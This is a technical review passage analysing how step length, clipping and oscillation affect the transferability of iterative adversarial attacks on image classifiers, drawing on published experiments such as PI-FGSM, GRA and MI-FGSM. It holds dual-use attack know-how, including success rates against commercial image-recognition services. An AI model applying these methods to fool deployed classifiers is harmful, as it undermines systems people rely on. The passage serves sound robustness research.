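Curvature also limits the angle missing from Theorem 1. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proves a limit on how much a network's input gradient can change, relative to its own size, between two nearby inputs, and this limit is tighter for models with less curvature. If the gradient changes by half its length, it can turn by at most 30 degrees, and this maximum angle shrinks with the size of the change. A step length harmless on a smooth surrogate may therefore be too long on a strongly curved one.

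*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same quadratic expansion for defence. The worst case over all perturbations of size $\epsilon$ has one term that grows with $\epsilon$ and the gradient, and another that grows with $\epsilon^2$ and the curvature. Solving for the $\epsilon$ at which a wrong class could overtake the true one gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction.

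All of these bounds describe a single model. They imply that long steps follow the surrogate's loss less accurately, but whether this matters for the victim has to be tested experimentally. Some of the detail that a long step misses may be specific to the surrogate, in which case missing it does not weaken the attack on the victim.

### Lengthening the steps

The obvious way to test longer steps is to keep the number of iterations fixed and make each step longer than $\epsilon/T$. Apart from any effect on direction, this makes perturbations larger on average, even though the limit on each pixel is still $\epsilon$. At the usual step length, a pixel that steps backward once in ten iterations finishes at $0.8\epsilon$. If the steps are 1.5 times as long and the attack clips after each one, the same pixel finishes at $\epsilon$ unless its backward step comes last.

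Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, varied a step-size constant from 0.5 to 2.0 in attacks on vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers. They ran ten iterations with a budget of 8/255. The average success rate over transformers, convolutional networks and adversarially trained convolutional networks changed as follows:

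| Step constant | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 20.05% | 34.42% | 42.72% | 43.97% | 44.63% | 44.73% | 44.56% |

They recommend 1.5, and the rates on both groups of convolutional networks peak there. The overall average is slightly higher at 1.75, and the rate on transformers is still rising at 2.0. The results from 1.25 to 2.0 all lie within one percentage point, so they seem roughly flat over that range.

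The steep drop below 1.0 probably comes from smaller perturbations. If the constant multiplies the usual $\epsilon/T$, as these results suggest, ten steps at 0.5 can't change any pixel by more than half its budget. That part of the sweep therefore compares perturbations of different sizes, and we can learn little from it about step length. Gao, Liu and colleagues suggest that moderately longer steps add some randomness and make the attack less dependent on the surrogate's exact gradient, while very long ones lose the gradient's guidance. They didn't test either idea separately from the size of the perturbation.

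An earlier experiment tested a much wider range of step lengths. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, multiplied the step by an amplification factor $\beta$, so that $\alpha = \beta\epsilon/T$. With $\epsilon = 16$ and ten iterations, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 lengthens the step from 1.6 to 16 pixel levels. Longer steps generally raised I-FGSM's success rate on victim models until the gains levelled off. They had no obvious effect when the attack used momentum.

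Their full attack, PI-FGSM, also reuses the movement that clipping removes. It adds up each pixel's steps, works out how far the total exceeds the budget, and spreads this excess over the neighbouring pixels:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big\{x_t + \beta\tfrac{\epsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J) + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(W * C_t)\Big\}.$$

Here $C_t$ is the excess, $W$ averages it over a small square around each pixel, and $\gamma$ is the number of pixel levels by which the extra term moves a pixel. The reasoning is that classifiers rely on whole regions of a picture, which differ between classifiers, so noise that covers patches should transfer better than noise in scattered pixels.

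The main results of PI-FGSM therefore combine the effects of two changes. We can roughly separate these effects using an appendix that reports results with $\gamma$ as low as one pixel level. The table averages success rates on four normally trained victim models, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Usual step | Longer step, $\gamma = 1$ | Longer step, best $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
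| I-FGSM | 22.5% | 34.6% ($\beta=10$) | 54.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 48.6% | 49.5% ($\beta=10$) | 58.5% |
| I-FGSM with random resizing | 40.1% | 58.8% ($\beta=2.5$) | 62.8% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 69.8% | 70.0% ($\beta=2.5$) | 72.6% |

Lengthening the step adds 12 to 19 points without momentum, although the small patch term may account for part of this. With momentum, it adds less than one point, which is about as much as repeated runs of PI-FGSM differ at the same settings. For the plain attack, spreading the excess over neighbouring pixels adds more than lengthening the step does.

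Gao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference that momentum makes to its steadying effect, which already helps the attack avoid poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss. A more mundane explanation is that momentum makes successive steps point the same way more often, so more pixels get close to the limit of the budget at the usual step length, and a longer step has less unused budget to fill.

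These results count against the claim that the usual step is too long to transfer well. If the main problem were that the step departs from the steepest direction, lengthening it should have lowered the success rate, but in these experiments the rate rose or stayed the same. The results don't prove that the direction errors are harmless, because the larger perturbations may have more than made up for them. None of the experiments held the average perturbation size constant while changing the step length.

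### What clipping does to very long steps

At $\beta = 10$, each step is as long as the whole budget. A pixel whose gradient always has the same sign reaches the edge in the first iteration, and clipping cancels its nine later steps. In general, clipping cancels a share $1 - 1/\beta$ of such a pixel's total movement, which is a third at $\beta = 1.5$ and nine tenths at $\beta = 10$. The cancelled movement is wasted but harmless, because the sign attack is meant to move the pixel to the edge.

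Long steps cause problems at pixels whose gradient changes sign. When steps are as long as the budget, clipping restricts a pixel's perturbation to $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$, and two gradients in a row with the same sign bring it to the limit on that side, whatever came before. Eight positive gradients therefore have no effect on the result if the last two are negative. With steps of 1.6, moving from one limit to the other takes 20 iterations, so early gradients still influence the result.

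This may be why Gao, Zhang and colleagues advise against large factors when the attack randomly resizes the image before each gradient calculation. The resizing changes some gradient signs by chance. Many small steps average these changes out, but with a few huge steps, the last random resizings largely determine each pixel's final value. The researchers themselves say only that the example may drift away from the optimum.

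Another experiment fixed PI-FGSM's step at the full 16 levels and varied only the number of iterations, whereas most studies change both together. Between 5 and 30 iterations, the average success rate on the four ordinary victims stayed between 53.7% and 55.2%. On four adversarially trained victims, it rose from about 33% at 5 iterations to 38% at 10 and then barely changed. So when each step spans the budget, extra iterations add little after the first ten. This result doesn't show whether they help at shorter step lengths, where a pixel needs more iterations to cross its range.

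In a targeted attack, the image has to end up in the region that the victim assigns to one chosen class, and a long step can also jump over that region. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020), by the same group, tested factors from 1 to 20 over 20 iterations, using several networks together as the surrogate. Any factor above 3 raised the success rate on the left-out network, in some cases by a wide margin, but for one of the stronger attacks on ResNet-50, a factor of 10 did better than 20. Targeted attacks that took a single step of the full budget did much worse than iterated ones, although single steps often transfer well in untargeted attacks.

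### Clipping only at the end

Since repeated clipping erases earlier steps, an attack can let the image leave the permitted region and bring it back once, after the last iteration. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Virtual Step and Auxiliary Gradients*, call the longer step a virtual step because it no longer corresponds to the change left in the finished image. They used 20 iterations with a budget of 16 levels, for which the usual step is 0.8 levels, and their full attack worked best with steps of about 1.8 to 2.3 levels.

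Suppose a pixel takes 15 steps forward and then 5 back, at 1.8 levels per step. If the attack clips after every iteration, the pixel stops at the limit of 16, and the backward steps then bring it down to 7. If the attack clips only at the end, the pixel moves out to 27 and back to 18, and is then clipped to 16, so the late reversals no longer pull it back from the limit. At the usual step of 0.8, the same pixel would finish at 8.

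The drawback is that the attack computes many of its gradients on images it isn't allowed to submit. The final clip then moves the example to a point where the attack has never measured the gradient. This didn't noticeably hurt the plain version of the full attack on the surrogates, as it fooled each of the four more than 99% of the time.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Xception, a related network, as the victim, the success rate rose from 13.8% for I-FGSM to 41.6%. This gain can't all be attributed to the virtual step, because in each iteration the attack also picked three wrong classes at random and took an additional sign step towards each. It therefore computed four gradients per iteration, compared with one for I-FGSM. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues also chose the step length and the number of extra classes by their success on three of the victims in the main test, which probably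 inflates the result.

They tested the virtual step alone on a variant of I-FGSM that smooths its gradients, with steps from about 0.26 to 2.6 levels. The success rate on victims rose with the step length and gradually flattened, while the rate on the surrogate stayed about the same. The bottom of this range has the same flaw as the 2025 sweep, since 20 steps of 0.26 levels use at most a third of the budget. The virtual step alone did not match the full attack at any step length.

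Zhang, Kuang and colleagues proposed a different mechanism. They observed that I-FGSM usually pushes an image only into a neighbouring class. They expected longer steps to push it into a more distant class, which a victim model would be less likely to confuse with the true one. Their ablation measured success rates but not the distance between classes, so it can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that more pixels finish at the edge of the budget.

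## What goes wrong when steps are short: oscillation

Shortening the steps to follow the surrogate's loss more closely fails in transfer attacks, and Yang and colleagues attribute this failure to update oscillation. They note that short steps usually work for attacks with full access to the network, such as PGD with 1,000 iterations.

### Oscillation around a peak

The simplest example has one pixel and the loss $J(x) = -|x|$, which peaks at 0. The gradient is $-1$ to the right of the peak and $+1$ to the left, so a sign step always points towards the peak, but its length never changes. Starting from 0.3 with a step of 1, the attack moves to $-0.7$, then back to 0.3, and keeps alternating between the two. With a step of 0.1, it comes within 0.1 of the peak and stays within that distance. It lands exactly on the peak because 0.3 is a multiple of 0.1, but from 0.35 it would end up alternating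 between 0.05 and $-0.05$.

Long steps therefore oscillate too, and more widely. In this example, shorter steps do better on the surrogate's own loss, so any harm they do to transfer needs a further explanation.

Much the same holds for many pixels at once if the loss is smooth. An entry of the gradient can only change sign if it changes by at least its own size, and Balles and colleagues' curvature limit caps the total change at $C\alpha$ per sign step. The pixels that reverse direction after a step of I-FGSM therefore satisfy

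$$\sum_{i\ \text{reversed}} |g_i| \;\le\; C\alpha .$$

As the steps get shorter, reversals occur only in pixels that account for less and less of the surrogate's gradient. There may still be many such pixels, and a reversal sets a pixel back by the same distance whether its gradient entry is large or tiny.

Short steps don't guarantee that the attack reaches a maximum, however. Adding up Balles and colleagues' bound over a whole run gives

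$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{J(x_T)-J(x_0)}{\alpha T} + \frac{C\alpha}{2}.$$

The left side is the average size of the gradient, which has to approach zero for the run to settle at a smooth peak. Shorter steps shrink the last term. But under the usual convention $\alpha T$ equals $\epsilon$, so extra iterations only divide the same total distance into smaller steps, and the denominator of the other term doesn't grow.

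*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested step lengths without that restriction. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations against classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, and measured the attacked model's own loss. They used seven step lengths, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/100$. Even at the shortest length, 1,000 steps could take a pixel across its whole permitted range five times.

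The loss levelled off after a few iterations at most step lengths. Extremely short steps delayed the levelling-off but did not improve the results. A larger comparison on 43 models tested steps of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, and the strongest fixed-step attack most often used momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$. Shortening the steps therefore improves the attacked model's own loss only up to a point, even with many iterations.

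### What reversals do to the perturbation

Reversals also make the finished perturbation smaller. At the usual setting of ten steps of 1.6/255, a pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends at 6.4/255, instead of the 16/255 it would reach without reversals. Taking more, shorter steps doesn't change this if the proportion of backward steps stays the same. For example, a pixel that takes 70 steps up and 30 down, at 0.16/255 each, also ends at 6.4/255.

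By contrast, a pixel whose gradient sign is close to random ends up closer to its starting value when the steps are shorter and more numerous, because the random moves cancel more completely. If each step is equally likely to go up or down, the average distance from the starting value is 3.9 levels after 10 steps of 1.6, 2.8 levels after 20 steps of 0.8, and 1.3 levels after 100 steps of 0.16. Real gradients are not this random, but any pixels that behave this way lose most of their perturbation when $T$ goes up.

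A pixel can also reverse because it has reached the value that maximizes the surrogate's loss. Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel has moved by 3 levels, regardless of the other pixels' values. With ten steps of 1.6, the pixel reaches 3.2 and then alternates between 1.6 and 3.2. With a hundred steps of 0.16, it reaches 3.04 and then alternates between 2.88 and 3.04. About four in ten steps go backward in both runs, but the pixel finishes near the peak each time. We therefore can't tell from the number of reversals alone whether they come from noise or from pixels that have reached their best values.

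Yang and colleagues describe the loss of distance with an inequality. If an attack splits one step of length $\alpha$ into $K$ steps of length $\alpha/K$, then

$$\left\|\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\right\|_2 \;\le\; \big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1)\big\|_2 .$$

They say this holds "in most cases", but it always holds if no gradient entry is exactly zero, because $K$ steps of $\alpha/K$ can move a pixel by at most $\alpha$.

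They also attribute the shortfall to the angles between successive gradients, which isn't quite right for sign steps. The gradients $(3,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,3)$ are 86 degrees apart, but both give the step $(1,1)$, so no distance is lost. The gradients $(3,\,0.1)$ and $(3,\,-0.1)$ are less than 4 degrees apart, but their sign steps, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, are at right angles, so the second pixel ends where it began.

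The cosine between two successive sign steps is $1-2f$, where $f$ is the share of pixels that reverse. On Inception-v3, Dong and colleagues found a higher cosine between successive updates for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, so momentum reduces reversals. They suggested that momentum might help the attack escape poor local maxima. They also noted that steadier updates give the perturbation a larger Euclidean length, which may improve transfer by itself.

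When Dong and colleagues raised the budget $\epsilon$ from 1 to 40 pixel levels, the success rates of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on a victim model grew roughly linearly. Shortening the steps while holding $\epsilon$ fixed may also shrink the perturbation, so a lower success rate could come from weaker noise alone.

### A ridge that sign steps cannot climb

In one dimension, shorter steps end closer to the peak. With two variables this can fail completely. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, studied sign steps as a way to train networks across several computers, since signs take less data to transmit than full gradients. They constructed a convex function on which sign descent never makes progress, whatever the step lengths. Turned upside down, so that the attack climbs, it is

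$$J(x_1,x_2) = -|x_1-x_2| - c\,|x_1+x_2|, \qquad 0<c<1 .$$

This loss has a sharp ridge along the line $x_1=x_2$, and the crest rises gently towards the maximum at $(0,0)$. Suppose, for example, that an attack starts just beside the crest at $(1.05,\,0.95)$. The gradient there is $(-1-c,\;1-c)$, so the sign step is $(-1,+1)$. A step of length 0.1 crosses the crest to $(0.95,\,1.05)$, where the gradient is $(1-c,\;-1-c)$. The sign step is now $(+1,-1)$, which returns the attack to its starting point.

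Each step raises one variable and lowers the other by the same amount, so $x_1+x_2$ stays at 2. The highest loss on that line is $-2c$, at $(1,1)$, so the attack cannot exceed it. This holds for short, long or gradually shrinking steps, unless a step lands exactly on the crest, where the gradient is undefined.

Both gradients have a component of $-c$ in each variable, which points along the crest towards the maximum, but the steep sides of the ridge determine both signs. If the attack adds the two gradients before taking the sign, the steep parts cancel and leave $(-2c,\,-2c)$, which gives the correct step $(-1,-1)$. MI-FGSM does this at the usual decay factor of 1. With a smaller factor $\mu$, an attack that crosses the crest at every step stays stuck if $c$ is below $(1-\mu)/(1+\mu)$.

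Karimireddy and colleagues also give a one-variable example in which sign steps go the wrong way. The gradient is 4 a quarter of the time and $-1$ the rest, so its average is positive and an attack should raise the variable. But three steps in four lower it. Because the size of a sign step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, more steps move the variable further in the wrong direction. Their gradients vary because training uses random samples of data. Attacks that randomly resize or shift the image before each gradient calculation could have the same problem.

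It is less clear how much the ridge explains in ordinary transfer attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that sign descent does converge under favourable conditions, including a smooth loss and gradients with little noise. Rounding off the ridge's sharp crest over a width $w$ on either side shows why, because it creates a strip along the top where both gradient entries point towards the maximum. Steps shorter than $cw$ always land in this strip and then climb along it, while longer steps can jump back and forth across it forever. On a rounded ridge, then, shortening the steps enough would stop the oscillation that Yang and colleagues say short steps cause.

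Networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16 use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and leave kinks in the loss, so ridges like this one may occur. But in the counterexample the attack fails to raise the surrogate's loss, whereas I-FGSM fools its surrogate almost every time. The counterexample therefore can't by itself explain why images that fool the surrogate fail to fool other networks.

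### Success rates with shorter steps

In their study of step length, Yang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and attacked five victim models. The average success rate of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM fell steadily as $\alpha$ shrank. The average for VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM, which add variance tuning to these attacks, rose slightly at first and then stayed level or dipped.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the older attacks ten times as many iterations, to match the number of gradient calculations in their own method. The table shows the average success rates on the five victims.

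| Surrogate | Attack | Usual iterations | Ten times as many | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | MI-FGSM | 68.2% | 67.1% | −1.1 |
| | NI-FGSM | 70.8% | 69.5% | −1.3 |
| | VMI-FGSM | 80.0% | 86.3% | +6.3 |
| | VNI-FGSM | 81.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 70.5% | 65.0% | −5.5 |
| | NI-FGSM | 75.7% | 70.0% | −5.7 |
| | VMI-FGSM | 84.5% | 89.5% | +5.0 |
| | VNI-FGSM | 87.9% | 90.2% | +2.3 |
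| Inception-v3 | MI-FGSM | 39.9% | 27.1% | −12.8 |
| | NI-FGSM | 47.4% | 34.3% | −13.1 |
| | VMI-FGSM | 55.8% | 56.1% | +0.3 |
| | VNI-FGSM | 62.1% | 59.9% | −2.2 |

Yang and colleagues specify only the number of iterations for this comparison. The step length in the longer runs was presumably $\epsilon/100$, since they set $\alpha=\epsilon/T$ elsewhere.

The harm depends heavily on the surrogate. MI-FGSM lost almost 13 points on Inception-v3 but only about one on VGG-16, and with 1,000 images the smaller loss could be chance. If reversals are responsible, they must be far more frequent or more damaging on Inception-v3, but Yang and colleagues did not count them on either network.

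Short steps don't always reduce transfer. The same increase in iterations that hurt MI-FGSM improved VMI-FGSM's transfer by five points or more on two surrogates. The effect evidently depends on which gradient the short steps follow. Yang and colleagues think variance tuning stabilises the direction and so limits oscillation. That is plausible, but gradients averaged over a neighbourhood may also depend less on details specific to the surrogate.

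In the longer setting, PGD reached 45.9% from VGG-16, 27.4% from ResNet-50 and 9.0% from Inception-v3, compared with 48.4%, 43.5% and 14.6% for I-FGSM with the usual ten iterations. The fall was largest on ResNet-50, and the order of the surrogates differs from the MI-FGSM results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step length, though, because PGD usually starts from a random point.

In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked Inception-v3 with adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50, using a budget of 16/255. The success rate of I-FGSM peaked at 37.1% with 2 iterations and fell to 15.5% with 20. With the usual $\alpha=\epsilon/T$, the step shrinks from 8 pixel levels to 0.8 over that range. The success rate of MI-FGSM also declined, but it was more stable.

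In their main comparison, I-FGSM scored 18.5% and MI-FGSM 36.3% on the same pair of networks at ten iterations. So most of I-FGSM's decline had already happened by ten iterations, the standard setting, and going to 20 lowered its score by only another three points. With two steps of 8 levels, I-FGSM did about as well as MI-FGSM did with ten steps of 1.6. Dong and colleagues had found a more gradual decline for I-FGSM, and MI-FGSM's score stayed high in their test.

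The size of the perturbation could explain part of this. With two steps, a pixel changes by 16 levels if the steps have the same sign and by 0 if they don't. If the signs are random, the root-mean-square change after $T$ iterations is $\epsilon/\sqrt{T}$, which falls from 11.3 levels at 2 iterations to 3.6 at 20. Tao and colleagues did not measure the size of the real perturbations along the curve, so how closely it followed this estimate is unknown.

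Tao and colleagues blame the fixed step length. They rewrite a sign step as an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size:

$$\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\,g_i .$$

Near a peak of the surrogate's loss, $g_i$ approaches zero, so the multiplier $\alpha/|g_i|$ grows without limit. Standard convergence proofs for gradient methods assume that the multiplier shrinks over time. Tao and colleagues plotted the multiplier for one randomly chosen pixel in both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM and found that it fluctuated with no sign of shrinking.

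This describes the same back-and-forth motion as the $-|x|$ example, and it has the same problem as an explanation of the curve. Each step still moves the pixel by $\alpha$, which is ten times smaller at 20 iterations than at 2, and overshooting a peak by 0.8 levels should do less harm than overshooting it by 8. In their supplementary material, Tao and colleagues interpret the declining success rate on victims as a sign of overfitting to the surrogate, which wouldn't require oscillation.

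### Counting the reversals: the Gradient Relevance Attack

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence that pixels reverse direction. They ran five attacks, including MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. After ten steps of 1.6 levels, the average pixel had changed by only 10 to 11 levels of the 16 allowed.

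Zhu and colleagues considered two explanations: many pixels might stop changing partway through the run, or they might keep changing but reverse direction. They compared each iteration with the next for MI-FGSM and one other attack. More than 95% of the pixels kept changing throughout, which ruled out the first explanation. More than half of the update signs were still changing at the end of the run. They give the example of a pixel that alternates between 20.0 and 21.6.

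An average change of 10 to 11 levels corresponds to between 1.6 and 1.9 backward steps out of ten. Each backward step can cause at most two changes of direction, so on average no more than 42% of pixels can have changed direction between one iteration and the next. If more than half changed direction at the end, far fewer must have done so earlier. That is odd for MI-FGSM, whose running total of gradients should become harder to reverse as it grows. The average change in pixel value is probably the safer measure, and it implies that reversals leave about a third of the budget unused at the usual step length. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with shorter steps, so their result doesn't show that shortening steps makes reversals more common.

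They don't regard every reversal as harmful, since moving back and forth can help locate the best value. The trouble, in their view, is that a fixed step prevents the pixel from getting any closer to it. Their Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) therefore gives each pixel a multiplier $M$, which they call a decay indicator, and reduces it whenever the pixel's direction changes:

$$M_{t+1,i} = \begin{cases} M_{t,i} & \text{if } \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1,i})=\mathrm{sign}(g_{t,i}),\\ \eta\, M_{t,i} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t+\alpha\, M_{t+1}\odot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

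Here $g$ is the accumulated momentum and the attenuation factor $\eta$ is 0.94. The multiplier starts at $1/\eta$. Because $g_0=0$, the first update counts as a sign change for every pixel. This brings the multiplier to 1, so the first step has the usual length.

The decay indicator shortens steps only modestly, since a pixel that reverses at every opportunity still takes a tenth step of 0.92 levels, 57% of the usual length. The indicator also doesn't restore the distance lost to reversals. If a pixel moves up three times, down once, up twice, down once, up twice and down once, it ends 6.4 levels from its original value with fixed steps and 6.1 levels with the decay indicator. The indicator would therefore do little to help if reversals hurt transfer mainly by making the perturbation smaller.

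GRA also changes the gradient itself. At each iteration it computes gradients at 20 random points around the current image, up to 56 pixel levels away in each pixel value, and averages them. It then combines this average $\bar G$ with the gradient $G$ at the current image:

$$W = s\,G + (1-s)\,\bar G, \qquad s=\cos(G,\bar G).$$

When the two gradients agree, the attack relies mostly on $G$. When they differ, it gives more weight to $\bar G$, which draws on 20 points instead of one. The attack then adds the result, $W$, to the momentum total in place of the ordinary gradient. A variant that compares $G$ with each of the 20 gradients separately did slightly worse on average.

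GRA images made with Inception-v3 as the surrogate fooled three normally trained victims 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.7% for VMI-FGSM and 72.5% for VNI-FGSM. The gap was wider on three adversarially trained victims, where GRA reached 52.0%, VMI-FGSM 27.2% and VNI-FGSM 28.9%. Zhu and colleagues also used four networks together as the surrogate and tested 150 of the resulting images on two commercial image-recognition services. GRA fooled Tencent's service 68.7% of the time and Baidu's 64.8%, compared with 57.3% and 54.0% for VNI-FGSM.

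The ablation helps separate the effect of the decay indicator from that of the averaged gradients. Zhu and colleagues varied $\eta$ from 0.5 to 1, where 1 switches the decay off, and held everything else fixed. Success rates were highest near 0.94, but over the whole range the average varied by no more than about five points on normally trained victims and two points on adversarially trained ones. GRA's lead over VMI-FGSM on the same two groups is about 17 and 25 points, so most of it must come from the gradient calculation. Zhu and colleagues also chose $\eta$ by its results on the victims used in the main test, which may slightly overstate the decay indicator's benefit.

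The number of sample points had a larger effect. Success rates on normally trained victim models rose quickly up to about 20 sample points and then levelled off, while those on adversarially trained models tended to keep rising beyond 50. With only five sample points, GRA fooled Inception-v4 78.1% of the time, slightly more often than VNI-FGSM did with 20.

Tao and colleagues measured GRA again in 2026 on a wider set of networks, including vision transformers. Averaged over six victims per surrogate, GRA's success rate was 71.8% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 74.9% with a vision transformer, compared with 54.1% and 63.2% for VMI-FGSM. With VGG-16, however, the two attacks were nearly equal, at 61.4% and 61.1%. VGG-16 was also the surrogate where extra iterations harmed MI-FGSM least in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

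## Whether oscillation or fitting to the surrogate causes the loss

An attack that takes many short steps may also transfer badly because it follows the surrogate's loss too closely. Some patterns raise the surrogate's loss but not the loss of other models, and short steps find more of these patterns than longer steps do. Researchers usually call this overfitting to the surrogate.

Suppose the surrogate's loss peaks when one pixel has moved by 6 levels, while the victim's loss keeps rising up to the limit of 16. A single step of 16 overshoots the surrogate's peak but raises the victim's loss as far as the limit allows. Ten steps of 1.6 leave the pixel at 6.4, and a hundred steps of 0.16 leave it at about 6. The shorter steps reach a higher loss on the surrogate, but they move the pixel little more than a third of the distance that would maximize the victim's loss.

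This pixel reverses repeatedly and uses less than half its budget, as it would under Yang and colleagues' account of oscillation. The two explanations differ over the surrogate's loss. Yang and colleagues think short steps leave the image stuck at a poor local maximum of that loss. In the fitting account, the surrogate's loss is high, but the victim's loss has stopped rising with it.

A related explanation concerns the shape of the surrogate's loss around the finished image. If the image sits on a narrow peak, a small difference between the two models may be enough for the victim to have no peak there. The three accounts make these predictions for attacks with many short steps:

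| | Oscillation | Fitting to the surrogate | Sharp maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversals | More as steps shorten | Possible, at pixels that have reached the surrogate's preferred value | Likely near the peak |
| Perturbation size | Shrinks | May shrink or grow | No clear prediction |
| Gradient alignment | Need not change | Falls during the run | Falls near the peak |
| Surrogate's loss | Stalls at a low value | Keeps rising after the victim's stalls | High at the image, much lower close by |

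Success rates on the surrogate can't settle the last row, since nearly every iterative attack fools its surrogate.

### One step against several

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM on ResNet-18 for one to five iterations, splitting a fixed budget of 16/255 equally across the steps ($\alpha=\epsilon/T$). Two iterations were enough to fool the surrogate every time. On five other networks, including two vision transformers, a single step transferred better than four or five steps.

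They conclude that the directions an attack finds near the clean image are the ones that models share most. Classifiers trained on the same photographs use similar features in ordinary pictures, but an adversarial example is unlike anything in the training data. The further the image moves from the original, the more the models' responses may differ.

The first step has the same signs for every $T$. A one-step attack uses the whole budget on that direction, while a five-step attack uses a fifth of it there and the rest on four new gradients from the surrogate. In this experiment, the new gradients made the attack stronger against the surrogate and weaker against the victims, as the fitting account predicts.

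But the single step also makes the largest perturbation the budget allows, while reversals shrink the five-step perturbation. A fair test would enlarge the five-step perturbation to 16 levels at every pixel, keeping each sign, before trying it on the victim models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't report this test. They did try steps that shrink during the run, which give the early directions more weight, but these gained less than three points on average and still did worse than the single step.

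*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports a similar decline for models that classify video from both picture and sound. I-FGSM transferred less well with more iterations, and momentum reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The paper attributes the decline to both overfitting to the surrogate and getting stuck in a local optimum, but does not separate their effects.

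### More iterations without shorter steps

If fitting alone caused the loss, extra iterations should reduce transferability even when the step length stays the same. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) provides data to check this. It reports success rates after 10 to 400 iterations, with the step fixed at 2/255 and the budget at 16/255. The table averages its untargeted results over eleven surrogate-victim pairs drawn from ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

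| Iterations | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 45.5% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 66.3% | 66.1% |
| I-FGSM with random resizing | 62.1% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

I-FGSM gained about 12 points between 10 and 100 iterations, with an increase on every pair, and then stayed level. MI-FGSM barely changed. Neither attack showed the decline that researchers find when they shorten the steps as they add iterations.

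The contrast is clearest when Inception-v3 is the surrogate. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, going from 10 to 100 iterations lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by almost 13 points, presumably with steps a tenth as long. In the fixed-step experiment, the same increase changed the success rate from 58.5% to 59.1% against ResNet-50 and from 57.4% to 56.2% against DenseNet-121. The two experiments did not use all the same victims, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

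So the number of gradients taken from the surrogate can't cause the loss of transferability by itself. The shorter steps matter, either because reversals leave the perturbation smaller or because short steps follow finer detail in the surrogate's loss function. With steps of 2/255, a pixel can cross its whole permitted range in 16 iterations, so a run of 100 leaves ample time to make up for early reversals. The gain from a larger perturbation could then hide some harm from fitting to the surrogate. This would explain why I-FGSM, which reverses more often than MI-FGSM, had more to gain from the extra iterations.

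### Gradient alignment along the path

If fitting causes the loss, the surrogate's gradient should also become a worse guide to the victim as the attack proceeds. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. They ran I-FGSM with steps of $\epsilon/100$ and found that gradient alignment at the current image fell after some initial iterations.

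The result is an average over ten pairs of models, but every model was a VGG-19. It may not hold for pairs with different architectures, where alignment could start lower and have less room to fall.

Li and colleagues trace the divergence to two parts of the gradient calculation. One is the pattern of active and inactive units in the later layers. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores, which the network converts into probabilities. For cross-entropy, this gradient is $p-y$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

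I-FGSM soon makes the surrogate confident in some wrong class, and the gradient then pushes the image further towards that class. The victim may still rank the true class first and different classes after it, so its gradient points in a different direction. Li and colleagues describe a kind of vicious circle, in which each step on the surrogate can widen this difference.

To test this, they replaced the surrogate's probabilities and, separately, its activation patterns with the victim's. Either replacement made the examples transfer much better. Replacing the probabilities helped more early in the run, and replacing the activation patterns helped slightly more at the end. This identifies where the gradients differ, although any information from the victim would be expected to help.

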